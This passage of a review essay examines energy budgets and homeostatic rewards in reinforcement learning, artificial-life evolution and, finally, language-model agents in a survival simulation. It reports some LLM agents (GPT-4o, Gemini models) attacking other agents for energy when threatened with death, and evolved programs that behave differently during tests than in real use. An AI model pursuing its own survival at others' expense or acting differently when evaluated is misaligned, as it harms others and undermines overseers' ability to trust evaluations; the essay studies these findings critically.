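An animal can't wait for a meal to be digested before it learns that eating was worthwhile. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain uses taste and smell to estimate how much a meal will reduce the drive, and that this estimate determines the reward. The body's state still depends on what the food actually contains.

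Keramati and Gutkin tested the idea against an experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, to the mouth in one group and straight to the stomach in the other. Animals that received it by mouth soon switched to the yellow key, and stopped pecking once they had drunk enough. Those that received it in the stomach never switched, although the water would have met their need equally well. The simulated agents behaved like the animals in both groups. Keramati and Gutkin similarly explain saccharin's appeal by its taste, which leads animals to expect calories it doesn't contain.

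During review at eLife, the journal that published the paper, someone objected that people and many animals do things that don't serve homeostasis, such as overeating and taking drugs. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for eating it. In the example above, a full agent loses 9 by eating 3 more units, but a bonus of 10 makes the net reward 1, so it eats. In their simulations, agents given such food settled above their set point.

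The bonus lets the theory describe overeating, but it also weakens the theory because it doesn't derive from any need. If a modeller can add bonuses wherever animals depart from homeostasis, the idea that reward derives from need becomes hard to test. An artificial homeostatic agent learns to pursue a fall in its *estimated* drive, so if something other than meeting the need lowers the estimate, the agent can learn to seek that instead and starve.

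### Behaviour that nobody rewarded directly

The theory is most interesting when the agent does something the reward doesn't specify, such as preparing for a need that hasn't arisen yet. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance.

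Keramati and Gutkin gave simulated agents the same cue and a choice between warming up and doing nothing. The agents learned to warm up when the cue appeared, even though their temperature was exactly at the set point and warming moved it away. They gained nothing from the warming itself, but benefited because it made the later drop in temperature smaller. A thermostat that responds only to the present temperature can't prepare for a drop in this way.

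*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, a review by Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), describes a similar detour when needs affect one another. A fever raises the body's temperature above normal but helps to clear an infection, so it can bring the whole body back to normal sooner. An agent that looks far enough ahead can accept a larger deviation now to reduce its total deviation over time.

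A hungry agent usually can't correct its energy level by internal adjustment alone, so it has to go and find food. Naoto Yoshida, Tatsuya Daikoku and colleagues reported in 2024 that simulated agents learned whole-body movement as a side effect of regulating their internal state. Some of these agents received images and other sensory inputs and chose continuous movements rather than picking from a short list. The group's earlier paper, *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* (2021), also reported adaptive behaviour that developed from low-level motor control. The reward didn't specify how to walk or that walking was worth doing.

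A later experiment, in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation* (Yoshida, 2025), tested whether an agent would learn to explore without a reward for exploring. The agent has one essential variable, its energy, with a set point of 0. At each step it can rest or try one of three sources, only one of which contains food. The right source delivers food 90 per cent of the time, and there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that the food moves. The agent's energy falls by 0.05 per step and rises by 0.12 when it eats. The agent dies if its energy reaches 1 or −1; otherwise the run ends after 2,000 steps. The drive is the square of the energy level, and the reward is 100 times the fall in drive, minus a small penalty for any action other than resting.

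With these numbers, an agent that starts at 0 and finds no food dies in about 20 steps. An agent that chooses one of the three sources at random each time takes in an average of 0.036 units per step, which is less than the 0.05 it uses. But an agent that has found the food can't keep eating, because it would gain a net 0.058 units per step and die of excess after about 17 steps. It has to alternate between eating and resting, and start searching again when the food moves.

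Yoshida compared agents that received different information. One received only its energy level and failed to survive for long, except when the food happened to stay in one place. Others also received their own previous action, and their neural networks had a memory that carried information from step to step. These agents survived much longer and learned to change sources when the food moved. They did better still when they received the last four energy readings instead of one. An agent that also received the reward as an input learned fastest.

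The agent that failed had the same body, limits and reward as the ones that succeeded, but it didn't know which source it had just tried, so it couldn't work out from a fall in energy which source was empty. The energy budget gave all the agents a reason to explore, but only some of them had what they needed to learn how.

*Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) studies the best possible strategies for such agents rather than how they learn them. Planning appears when resources are sparse. Changing the set point can also abruptly switch an agent from one kind of behaviour to another, even when its surroundings stay the same.

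These results support part of the claim that an energy budget can give an agent goals that nobody specified. Searching for food, warming up early and walking are good candidates for learned instrumental goals. But in every case the designers specified the final standard, which is closeness to the set points. An agent that learned to search because a designer rewarded it for each item of food would have achieved much the same kind of thing.

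### Can a single reward represent the need to survive?

The calculation that links reward to stability also shows how this kind of agent treats death. If the agent dies when its drive is D_T and learning counts no later rewards, its total reward is the same as if it had lived forever with its drive stuck at D_T. Death is therefore only finitely bad. In Yoshida's experiment, the agent dies at a distance of 1 from its set point, so dying is never worse than a loss of 100. If a designer also gave it a reward of 500 for a fatal task, that reward would outweigh the loss.

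An agent that instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step could have a worse problem. Its penalties would stop when it died, so in harsh surroundings it might get the highest total reward by dying early. This may be one reason why rewards based on the change in drive performed best in the 2021 comparison by Yoshida and colleagues.

An agent also can't learn from its own death that death is bad, but Keramati and Gutkin argue that it rarely needs to. In their simulation, an agent starts 30 units from its set point and can move one unit up or down at each step. At first it chooses at random, so the chance of z steps in the same direction is 1 in 2^z, and it usually turns back before it has gone far. Each step away from the set point also punishes the agent slightly, which makes the same step less likely next time. Over a million steps, one agent never went more than 40 units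 from its set point. Among 100,000 agents that took 1,500 steps each, the furthest any agent got was 61 units.

That would be reassuring if the deadly limit were 100, but some of these agents would have died if it were 35. The simulation also lets the agent reverse any step freely, which a starving agent that has wandered away from food cannot do.

Hamidi and Deacon raise a more basic objection. They accept that a drive function can combine several needs into one number, but they deny that a single reward, maximised on average, can represent every goal that involves a lethal limit. An animal with such a limit needs to keep risk within bounds and gather food within those bounds.

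Suppose an animal can forage in a rich field for 10 units of food a day at a 2 per cent risk of death, or stay at home for no food and no risk. It must keep its average risk to 1 per cent. Its best plan is to forage on half of its days, picked at random, which gives it 5 units a day on average. A single reward that subtracts c units for each percentage point of risk cannot make this plan better than both always foraging and never foraging. Under that reward, foraging is worth 10 − 2c and staying at home is worth 0, so the animal should always forage if c is less than 5 and never forage if c is more than 5. If c is exactly 5, all plans are equally good.

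Preferences can also reverse. A second, poorer field might offer 4 units of food at a 1 per cent risk. An animal that forages every day must choose the poor field, because the rich one is too dangerous. But if the animal will stay at home half the time whichever field it chooses, the rich field comes within the limit and is the better choice. A single expected reward can't produce this reversal, because staying at home half the time halves the difference between the fields without changing which is better. In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues proved which conditions preferences must satisfy for a reward function to represent them. One of those conditions, independence, rules out such reversals.

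The mathematics is sound, but it may not describe survival. The example depends on a fixed allowance of risk, under which 1 per cent is acceptable and 1.01 per cent is not, however much food is at stake. An engineer might give a robot a rule like that, but a bacterium has no such allowance, and natural selection would tend to favour taking a little more risk for a lot more food. If the goal is to have the best chance of being alive next year, a single reward can represent it, with 1 for being alive and 0 for being dead. The lethal limit on energy then belongs in the description of the world, as the level at which the agent stops.

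Hamidi and Deacon's other argument concerns evolution. A reward can represent all goals only if any two outcomes can be compared, but they see no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are the better solution to the problem of persisting. This seems right but irrelevant to a single agent, because a grasshopper can prefer one leaf to another without ranking its own way of life against that of grass.

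Yoshida and colleagues have better support from research on learning. They cite a proof that rewards with several dimensions can express more than a single number can, and evidence that individual dopamine neurons respond to different features of a reward rather than all carrying one signal. They also describe simulations by Zack Dulberg and others in which each need had its own learner, and the learners competed to choose the next action. These agents explored and adapted better in complex, changing surroundings than agents with one combined reward. This is a good reason to keep needs separate when building an agent, but it doesn't show whose needs they are, because a designer can supply five separate standards as easily as one.

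### Agents that keep their options open

Some researchers have tried to do without set points. They reason that a dead agent can't do anything, so an agent that tries to keep as many options open as possible should stay alive for that reason alone.

Empowerment is one measure of an agent's options. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) explains it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what it later observes. If four actions lead reliably to four different observations, the agent's empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of those actions have the same result, it falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent stuck in a pit has zero empowerment because every action leaves it there.

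Under the maximum occupancy principle, which Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues proposed, an agent earns more reward at each step the less predictable its action is and, in some versions, the less predictable the next state is. Suppose it always chooses among four actions with equal probability, and so earns 2 bits per step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an agent that lives forever earns a discounted total of 20 bits, while one that dies after ten steps earns about 13. An agent that needs food to keep moving therefore has a reason to eat, even though food is not part of its reward. On this view, rewards such as food are a means to further activity, which reverses the usual idea that animals explore to find rewards.

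Kiefer replies that this works because the models represent death as a state that the agent can't leave and in which it has no choices, so it scores zero from then on. Real death increases disorder, because the boundary between the organism and its surroundings breaks down, so an agent that valued every kind of unpredictability should find it attractive. The agents in these models avoid death only because the modeller has already divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states.

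The occupancy models give a dead agent no entropy and count low entropy as bad. Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave their agent in a row of five places high entropy when dead and counted high entropy as bad. Death is the worst outcome in both cases, but it would be the best outcome if either used the other's scoring.

A defender of maximum occupancy can answer that the theory has always concerned only the variety of the agent's own actions, and the molecules of a corpse don't act. Kiefer notes that the main experiments counted only the variety of actions. This answer preserves the result, but it depends on distinguishing what the agent does from what merely happens to its parts. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's first condition for agency requires the system to make that distinction itself, whereas in these models the programmer makes it.

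### What the designer still supplies

In *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023) describe how to give an artificial agent an internal state. The designer must separate internal variables from external ones, limit how the two affect each other, and make the reward depend on the internal variables. They hope that agents built this way will choose their own goals. But each of these steps is a decision by the designer, who also has to choose a learning algorithm.

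| Method | What the designer supplies | What the agent can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Refuelling rule | Battery limit, charger, rule for when to return | Little or nothing |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | Essential variables, set points, drive function, discount rate, learning algorithm | How to find food, when to explore, how to prepare for a need |
| Reward with a separate limit on risk | What to maximise, what counts as risk, how much to allow, learning algorithm | How to divide its time between safe and risky actions |
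| Maximum occupancy | Actions and states, which states count as death, discount rate, method of choosing actions | How to stay active, including when to eat |

*Energentic Intelligence* (Karagöz, 2025) describes a simulated agent that harvests energy, produces heat and can move, compute or stay idle. The run ends if the agent uses up its energy or overheats. Karagöz calls its behaviour "not reward-seeking, but life-seeking", yet the agent learned by a standard reinforcement learning method from a reward that Karagöz tuned to favour suitable energy levels and temperatures. Another simulated agent harvested as much energy as it could, avoided failure and did no computing. Karagöz counts this as abandoning its purpose, although the agent would have succeeded if survival were the only aim.

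Set points are the hardest item to defend as the agent's own. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the same kind of reward for agents whose needs depend on one another, argues that a vulnerable body's set points are not arbitrary. That is plausible for a robot whose motor burns out at a certain temperature, because the material fixes the limit. It is less plausible for Yoshida's agent, whose limits of 1 and −1 could have been 2 and −2 without any other change to its body.

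Keramati and Gutkin suggest another way a set point could arise without anyone choosing it. Some biologists think that body weight, for example, has no target and settles where opposing processes balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that settling and having a set point are equivalent descriptions, because one can always write down a function that is lowest where the system settles and call it the drive. In Barandiaran and Egbert's protocell, this would make the healthy stable state a set point that follows from the chemistry. But it would also make the other stable state, death, a set point, so a weak cell that was dying would be reducing its drive and earning reward.

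## What evolves when simulated creatures must pay to stay alive?

Set points would be easier to defend as an agent's own if nobody had chosen them. One way to try to produce such set points is to let simulated creatures copy themselves with random errors, make them use energy to keep running, and see how their descendants behave.

In most artificial evolution, the designer writes a fitness function that scores every candidate, and the computer copies the candidates that score highest. When simulated creatures must spend energy to stay alive, selection can happen without a fitness function. Creatures that run out of energy disappear, and those that copy themselves before then leave descendants.

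The two methods can favour different creatures. Suppose food is plentiful, and creature A gathers 10 units of energy a day and uses 9, while creature B gathers 5 and uses 3. A fitness function that counts food gathered would favour A. But if each creature copies itself whenever it has stored 10 units, A's descendants double every 10 days and B's every 5. After 30 days there are 8 of A's kind and 64 of B's. Neither kind starves. The energy rule removes creatures that use more energy than they gather, and among the rest, those that copy themselves fastest become most common.

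### Tierra, Avida, PolyWorld and Sugarscape

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer populated by short programs that copy themselves. Ray treated processor time as equivalent to energy and memory as equivalent to space. Each program gets a slice of processor time in turn, whatever it does, so none can starve. When memory is about 80 per cent full, the system starts deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that make errors are deleted sooner. The selection pressure therefore comes from crowding, which favours programs that copy themselves quickly.

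Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions that could do nothing but copy itself, and he designed none of the programs that evolved from it. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. One kind arose when a single changed bit made a program measure its own length as 45 instead of 80. Its offspring lacked the instructions for copying, but they could run those instructions in a neighbour's code. Other programs evolved resistance to this parasite, and new parasites evolved that got round it. Then came hyper-parasites, which captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. They drove the parasites extinct and gave rise to programs that could reproduce only in groups. Cheats then evolved that exploited these groups.

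Avida, which Adami and Brown presented in 1994, also contains self-copying programs, but its designers reward particular tasks. A program that solves a task earns extra processor time, which speeds up its built-in copying instruction (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*). In 2003, Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that complex logical operations evolved in Avida by building on simpler ones.

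PolyWorld came closer to a full energy budget. Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* described creatures with simple vision and a small neural network for a brain. They use energy to eat, mate, fight, move, turn, focus their eyes and light up their faces. Every neuron and connection also uses energy, and stronger creatures use more energy for everything. They regain energy by eating the bodies of other creatures or food that grows in the world, and die if their health energy reaches zero.

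Creatures with random brains rarely manage to feed and mate, so Yaeger began most runs with a temporary fitness function. It rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and having energy left at death. Once births alone could sustain the population, the computer stopped creating new creatures and the function no longer mattered. Populations varied in how long they needed this help, from not at all to the entire run.

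The first successful creatures had simple strategies. "Frenetic joggers" ran straight ahead at full speed, always trying to eat and mate, in a world whose edges wrapped round. "Edge runners" circled the border, where they met both mates and dead bodies. Other creatures later evolved to flee or fight back when attacked, and some slowed down when they reached food. In Yaeger's latest run, a population evolved to seek out food and circle it while eating.

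In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell created in the 1990s, agents live on a 50-by-50 grid with two areas rich in sugar. Each agent burns sugar at its own rate and dies when it runs out. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, explain that agents that seek only sugar end up spread across the grid in roughly the same pattern as the sugar. When modellers add other abilities and preferences, trade, borders and segregation can emerge. Researchers have since put language models into similar worlds, but the original agents followed fixed rules, including one that Epstein and Axtell wrote to send each agent towards the best place it could see. The agents' food-seeking therefore did not evolve.

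### A penalty on running time

Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand. Cicala and colleagues instead began with 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each. When two programs meet, the computer joins them into one 64-byte block of memory and runs up to 512 instructions. Occasionally this random code copies one half over the other. Code that reliably does this spreads through the population.

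Before an encounter, the computer tests whether a program can calculate a particular polynomial, such as n² + n. A program that fails still gets its encounter with probability 0.3. For a program that passes, the probability is

p = 1 − C × k/512,

where k is the average number of steps it used in the test and C is the strength of the penalty. With C = 0.3, a correct program that stops after 64 steps gets an encounter about 96 per cent of the time, and one that runs to the limit gets it 70 per cent of the time. With C = 0.7, the correct program that runs to the limit does no better than one that fails.

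Cicala and colleagues tried eight values of C, from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs at each. As the penalty rose, programs ran for fewer steps because they evolved to use an instruction that halts them once they have the answer. The overall rate at which solutions emerged did not change. The programs could not get shorter because the experiment fixed their length at 32 bytes.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt during the test but not during an encounter, when an early halt could prevent them from copying themselves. They told the two apart by checking register D, a storage slot in the processor. This slot holds the input, a number from 0 to 15, during the test and always starts at 0 during an encounter. Higher penalties made this behaviour somewhat more common.

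Cicala and colleagues call the penalty a metabolic constraint, but they use the term differently from how it was used for the foragers and robots above, because the programs have no energy store that could run out. A slow program gets fewer chances to copy itself, but a program that fails the test incurs no penalty, however long it runs.

Some of the evolution happened even without the penalty or the test. The first programs to copy themselves filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, but programs that needed only a few bytes to copy themselves later replaced them. This replacement also happened, more slowly, when the researchers removed the test. Compact programs tolerate mutation better, and under the test they also have room for code that solves the task.

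When Cicala and colleagues gave the whole population a single task, programs evolved to solve only the simpler tasks. They solved harder polynomials when different areas had different tasks and about 5 per cent of encounters could be with a partner from anywhere in the population. Code that had evolved for an easier task could then serve as a starting point for a harder one. But programs solved more of the hard tasks when the computer copied them, so requiring them to evolve their own way of reproducing did not help them solve problems.

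### When programs can steal energy

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, gave similar programs a limited energy budget. Each of 16,384 programs receives 24 units of energy per round and can hold up to 255. Executing an instruction uses 1 unit. Programs run in pairs, at the same time and in shared memory, and a program's chance of executing the next instruction equals its share of the pair's combined energy. If one has 90 units and the other 30, the first is three times as likely to execute the next instruction. A program with no energy can't execute any instructions, but its partner can still overwrite it.

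Programs can also execute an instruction called STEAL, which takes a fixed amount of energy from the partner but delivers only 80 per cent of it. The rest disappears. Suppose copying costs 11 units and a theft takes 16. Each program's change in energy over the round is then:

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

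A program gains more by stealing whatever its partner does, but two programs that steal from each other each gain less than two that leave each other alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in standard models with random partners and no memory of past encounters, all players usually end up stealing.

In these simulations, stealing stayed limited even when the computer paired programs at random, as long as they all received the same supply. Jha and colleagues explain that thieves waste the energy they need to finish copying themselves, while programs that don't steal build up reserves, run faster and can overwrite a thief before it finishes. The researchers call not stealing "cooperation", although the programs that don't steal still reproduce by overwriting their partners.

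Wasted energy does not fully explain why cooperation survived. In a simpler model, Jha and colleagues changed only when they compared energy levels to decide who reproduced. Thieves took over the population if the comparison came after an encounter, because they could use what they had just stolen, while cooperators took over if it came before. They propose that cooperation survived in the full simulation partly because programs could evolve how and when they copied themselves.

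The result was different when some places supplied much more energy than others. Populations in which programs interacted with random partners stayed simple and low on energy. Jha and colleagues call this collapse, though the programs did not die out. Populations in which programs interacted only with neighbours did much better. Efficient programs evolved first in the rich areas and then spread to the poorer ones.

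In another version, programs received free energy only when their reserves were low and could earn more by doing sums. They solved fewer sums as free energy became easier to get. Each program could work alone, adding a constant to its own number, or do a joint sum, adding its own number to its partner's. If both did the joint sum, each earned 144 units, compared with 120 if both worked alone. If only one did the joint sum, it earned 48 and its partner earned 168. A program therefore earned more by working alone whatever its partner did, but most populations evolved to do the joint sum. They solved far fewer joint sums when programs had to find a way to communicate their numbers instead of reading them directly.

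### Genesis and its controls

*Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness* (Sharma, 2026) tried to remove the stated objective altogether. In its system, Genesis, 512 agents live on a grid where two chemicals react and spread. Each agent senses nearby concentrations and its own energy, and can move, secrete a chemical or stay idle. Each genome carries a penalty, and the main part of it grows with the genome's length to the power 1.5, so that part is eight times as large for a genome four times as long. The system rejects any offspring whose genome has a penalty above a limit.

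Agents began with a fitness score based on how fast they gained energy. Sharma reduced the score's weight to zero over 2,000 generations and ran the system for 10,000 generations in all. Seven of the 12 runs kept evolving. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 82 per cent. In all seven, the complexity of the agents' behaviour stopped growing at about the same level.

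Requiring energy to maintain genomes was not enough by itself to keep evolution going, so the simulation also used two regulators. One tightened or relaxed the limits to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable. The other cut back dominant lineages and reintroduced old genomes from an archive when novelty fell. Removing either one caused more than 90 per cent of runs to fail.

Sharma then tested whether agents could exceed the complexity ceiling by changing their own surroundings. In one group, agents used 0.05 units of energy to secrete a chemical. In the sham group, agents ran the same code and used the same amount of energy, but no chemical appeared, so any difference between the groups would have to come from the chemical rather than the energy used. After ten runs of 50,000 generations in each group, the complexity of agents' actions was 0.068 in both, and neither group had exceeded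 the ceiling.

This is a good control for the effect of the chemical, but it doesn't isolate the effect of energy, because both groups had to spend energy. A later version let the agents' networks grow as the agents evolved, and the networks became more complex. That evidence is preliminary because it came from four runs, and most of the follow-up tests examined a system grown from a single random seed.

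### Removing the energy link

In an ablation, an experimenter removes part of a system to find out what depended on it. To test an energy budget this way, the experimenter can break the link between what creatures do and the energy they gain, or between their energy and their chance of surviving or reproducing.

*Conchordal* (Takahashi, 2026) is a musical instrument in which each agent is a tone. In one experiment, a tone with a fixed pitch starts with 1 unit of energy, loses 0.5 units per second and regains up to 0.4 units per second if it harmonises well with a reference tone. Over 20 runs, the correlation between a tone's early harmony and its lifetime was about 0.70. When Takahashi turned off the energy gain, the correlation fell to zero.

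The ablation shows that harmony helped tones survive only by supplying energy. This was predictable from the rule, since without the gain every tone uses up its single unit of energy in about two seconds, whatever its pitch.

In an ablation whose outcome was harder to predict, Jha and colleagues let programs share energy without loss and stopped the free supply to any program with more than 128 units. A program above that limit could therefore give some energy away, collect its free supply and later get the energy back. The program with more energy always ran first in one condition, while the order was random in the other.

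When selection depended on energy, programs stole or shared significantly more, and their average energy rose. When selection was random, stealing and sharing brought no such gain. Evolution had therefore favoured these behaviours because of their effect on energy. But selection based on energy did not always lead to cooperation. With thefts of a fixed size, stealing spread through much of the population when each program used its own energy to run instructions. Sharing spread instead when the energy came from whichever program owned the memory being used.

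### Is an energy rule a hidden objective?

In a world that never changes, with creatures that don't affect one another, an energy rule is largely equivalent to a fitness function. For creatures A and B above, evolution would increase a simple score: the energy a creature saves per day, divided by the energy needed to make a copy. The designer chose the energy requirements that determine this score. An engineer could remove the energy rule, rank creatures by the score and select the same creatures.

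The objection is weaker when creatures affect each other. Tierra's 45-instruction parasite can't reproduce alone, but it thrives among programs whose copying code it can use. No fixed score for a program in isolation could capture this. Ray argued that freely evolving creatures would discover "implicit fitness functions that we would never think of". On this view, the designer sets how many resources each activity uses, but whether an activity benefits a creature also depends on the other creatures.

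Designers often add explicit aims as well, and this makes some systems better tests than others.

| System | Energy or its equivalent | What the designers also specify |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Processor time, which every program receives | A first program that can copy itself |
| Avida | Processor time, some of which programs must earn | Tasks that earn more time |
| PolyWorld | Food energy, spent on action and on the brain | A temporary fitness function, if the population needs it |
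| Sugarscape | Sugar, which agents burn at each step | How agents choose where to move |
| Digital primordial soup | No store, but slow programs get fewer encounters | A polynomial for each area |
| *Tapes Together Strong* | Energy, spent on every instruction | No task in the basic version, sums in another |
| Genesis | Individual energy and a limit on genome cost | Regulators and, by one description, several criteria for selection |

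Sharma argues that the genome cost in Genesis is not an objective, because the system only rejects genomes above the limit and doesn't favour those with the lowest cost. But *The fitness function is the bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the same 12 runs, describes selection as "Pareto-based" on survivability, resource efficiency and stable interactions. In Pareto-based selection, one agent beats another if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. Someone still had to choose the measures, even if the system never combines them into one score. The later version also protects new designs from "fitter incumbents", which implies some ranking by fitness.

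The post also gives a value of 245 for a measure of evolutionary activity that it defines as a fraction, so the number is hard to interpret. For these reasons, Genesis is weaker evidence of evolution without an objective than Tierra is, even though Tierra is 35 years older.

### How much depends on the prices?

Even without an explicit aim, small changes to the rules can change what evolves. In Tierra, a setting determines how much processor time a program gets for its size. If every program gets the same slice, a 40-instruction program has twice as much time per instruction as an 80-instruction one, so evolution favours short programs. If slices grow in proportion to size, neither program has this advantage, and if they grow faster than size, evolution favours long programs. So the shrinking of Tierra's programs under one setting doesn't show that competition for energy generally produces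 simplicity.

In PolyWorld, the creatures' behavior depended heavily on whether parents had to give their own energy to their offspring. In early versions they did not, so each birth added energy to the world, and creatures that Yaeger called "indolent cannibals" became common. They stayed close to their parents and offspring, and mated with, fought, killed and ate one another. Once parents had to supply the energy, these groups appeared only occasionally, near corners where creatures with poor motor skills got stuck.

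Jha and colleagues tested prices more systematically. They varied both the amount a theft took and the fraction that reached the thief, with ten runs for each combination. The fraction made little difference to the proportion of thieves, which stayed between about 17 and 21 per cent. The amount mattered more, but not in a simple way:

| Energy taken per theft | Average proportion of thieves |
|---|---|
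| 4 | 11% |
| 8 | 17% |
| 16 | 31% |
| 24 | 8% |
| 32 | 23% |
| 64 | 30% |

This pattern does not fit well with the idea of a "starvation limit" above which thieves ruin themselves. In a separate test without mutation, stealing fell sharply when the amount taken per theft rose from 16 to 32 units, but in this comparison thieves were almost as common at 64 units as at 16. The different encoding of STEAL, which made it easier to evolve and harder to lose, may explain part of the discrepancy. Cooperation survived across the whole range but was much more secure at 24 units than at 16 or 64, so testing only one amount could have been misleading.

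The size of the world also affects what evolves. In experiments described in the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, Aaron Walsman and his team found that small worlds gave unpredictable results. A useful behaviour could emerge and then disappear because of an early accident or the spread of a harmful mutation. Larger populations had more time to recover. A single run in a small world is therefore poor evidence that an energy budget reliably produces any particular behaviour.

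### Food-seeking as a goal or a reflex

A creature can evolve to get food without looking for it. The frenetic joggers ate well because anything that ran in a straight line through their world came across enough food. An observer who saw only how much they ate might have thought they were good foragers.

The indolent cannibals' main advantage in living together turned out to be that mates were always nearby. They had seemed to stay together because they fed on each other's bodies, but similar colonies still evolved when Yaeger ran another ablation in which dead creatures left no food.

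The programs that evolved to halt only during a test rely on register D being zero only in an encounter. However, one of the 16 possible test inputs is also zero, and given that input, such a program doesn't halt. Responding differently in the two situations makes these programs look more discerning, but they are using a reflex that works for 15 of the 16 test inputs.

The PolyWorld creatures that circled food are better candidates for having a goal. They used vision to find food and could learn during their lives. Yaeger attributed the behaviour to evolved connections between vision and movement but had not analysed the networks. A creature that turned towards anything green, whether it was starving or full, would behave in much the same way.

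PolyWorld would allow a direct test, because each brain receives the creature's energy level as an input. An experimenter could set that input to full while the real store ran down. If the creature then ignored food, its foraging would depend on its own condition, as the simulated bacterium's swimming did. If it kept circling, it would probably be responding to the food alone. The experimenter could also block the creature's usual route to food to see whether it found another. Passing both tests would be reasonable evidence of an instrumental goal, although an elaborate enough set of reflexes might also pass.

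An energy budget may even make such flexibility less likely to evolve. Neurons and connections use energy in PolyWorld, so if a simple reflex finds enough food, a creature with a larger brain uses more energy for no benefit. Flexibility should evolve only where the world varies enough for its benefits to outweigh the extra energy it uses.

Food-seeking is weak evidence that a creature has survival as its final goal. A PolyWorld creature has a gene that sets how much of its energy it gives to each offspring. A creature that never mated would keep that energy and might live longer, but its genes would die with it. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, so it can favour creatures that reproduce even when doing so shortens their lives.

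## What do language-model agents do when running out means shutdown?

PolyWorld's creatures inherited their behaviour from ancestors that had managed to feed, but a language model has no such ancestors. It is a program that learns to predict text, mostly written by people, and its makers usually train it further to act as a helpful assistant. It becomes an agent when another program repeatedly sends it a description of a situation, called a prompt, and carries out the action it writes in reply. If such an agent looks for food the first time it has an energy budget, the behaviour cannot have come from evolution or from reward under that budget.

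*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) puts eight models into a world based on Sugarscape. Agents live on a 30-by-30 grid and see the 5-by-5 area around them. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying still or sending a message uses 1, and reproducing uses 150. Each item of food adds 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies, and the simulation removes it. Agents can also give energy to their neighbours, or kill them and take their energy.

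The prompt contained these rules and a description of the agent's surroundings, but no instruction to survive, eat or reproduce. Its wording still wasn't neutral. It included statements that "you die" when energy runs out and that agents could "attack and kill" others to get their energy. It also included a request at every step for the agent's "thoughts and feelings".

The agents foraged anyway. GPT-4.1 did best when alone, with nearly 3,000 units of energy after 200 steps. All the models gathered two to three times as much energy when the prompt listed positions as coordinates instead of showing the same surroundings as a text map. The energy budget was the same in both cases, so foraging success depended heavily on how well the model could read its prompt.

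When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced and their population grew exponentially. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this reflects an intrinsic drive to reproduce. Such a drive would differ from self-preservation, because the 150 units of energy a parent used to reproduce would have kept it alive for another 150 steps at rest. The prompt may also have encouraged reproduction, since this was one of the few actions available and the example prompt in their paper includes a list of the agent's descendants.

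### Two agents and no food

In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other could at most double that. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version that added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Shared when told it was a game |
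|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper doesn't state how many trials these percentages are based on, but there were almost certainly six per model and version. Every figure is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported standard deviations are also consistent with six trials. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 shared an average of 0.333 times per trial, with a standard deviation of 0.816, which is the result if it shared twice in one trial and never in the other five.

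GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials by default and in one of six when told it was a game. Fisher's exact test gives about an 8 per cent chance of a gap at least that large if the extra sentence made no difference. A score of zero is also weak evidence that a model never attacks, because a model that attacked in 30 per cent of trials would still have about a 12 per cent chance of making no attacks in six.

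Masumori and Ikegami interpret GPT-4o's change as a sign that its aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, which the game sentence switched off. But the sentence left the energy store and the rule about death exactly as they were. If the effect is real, it shows that a few words can matter more than the budget. (Their discussion says that Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking only under the default prompt, but their table shows the reverse.)

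In preliminary runs, replacing "attack and kill" with "attack" or "attack and eliminate" gave similar results, so the word "kill" probably wasn't responsible for the attacks. The researchers report no such check on "die". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked in longer runs with food and up to 60 agents, so attacks weren't limited to starvation.

### Treasure behind poison

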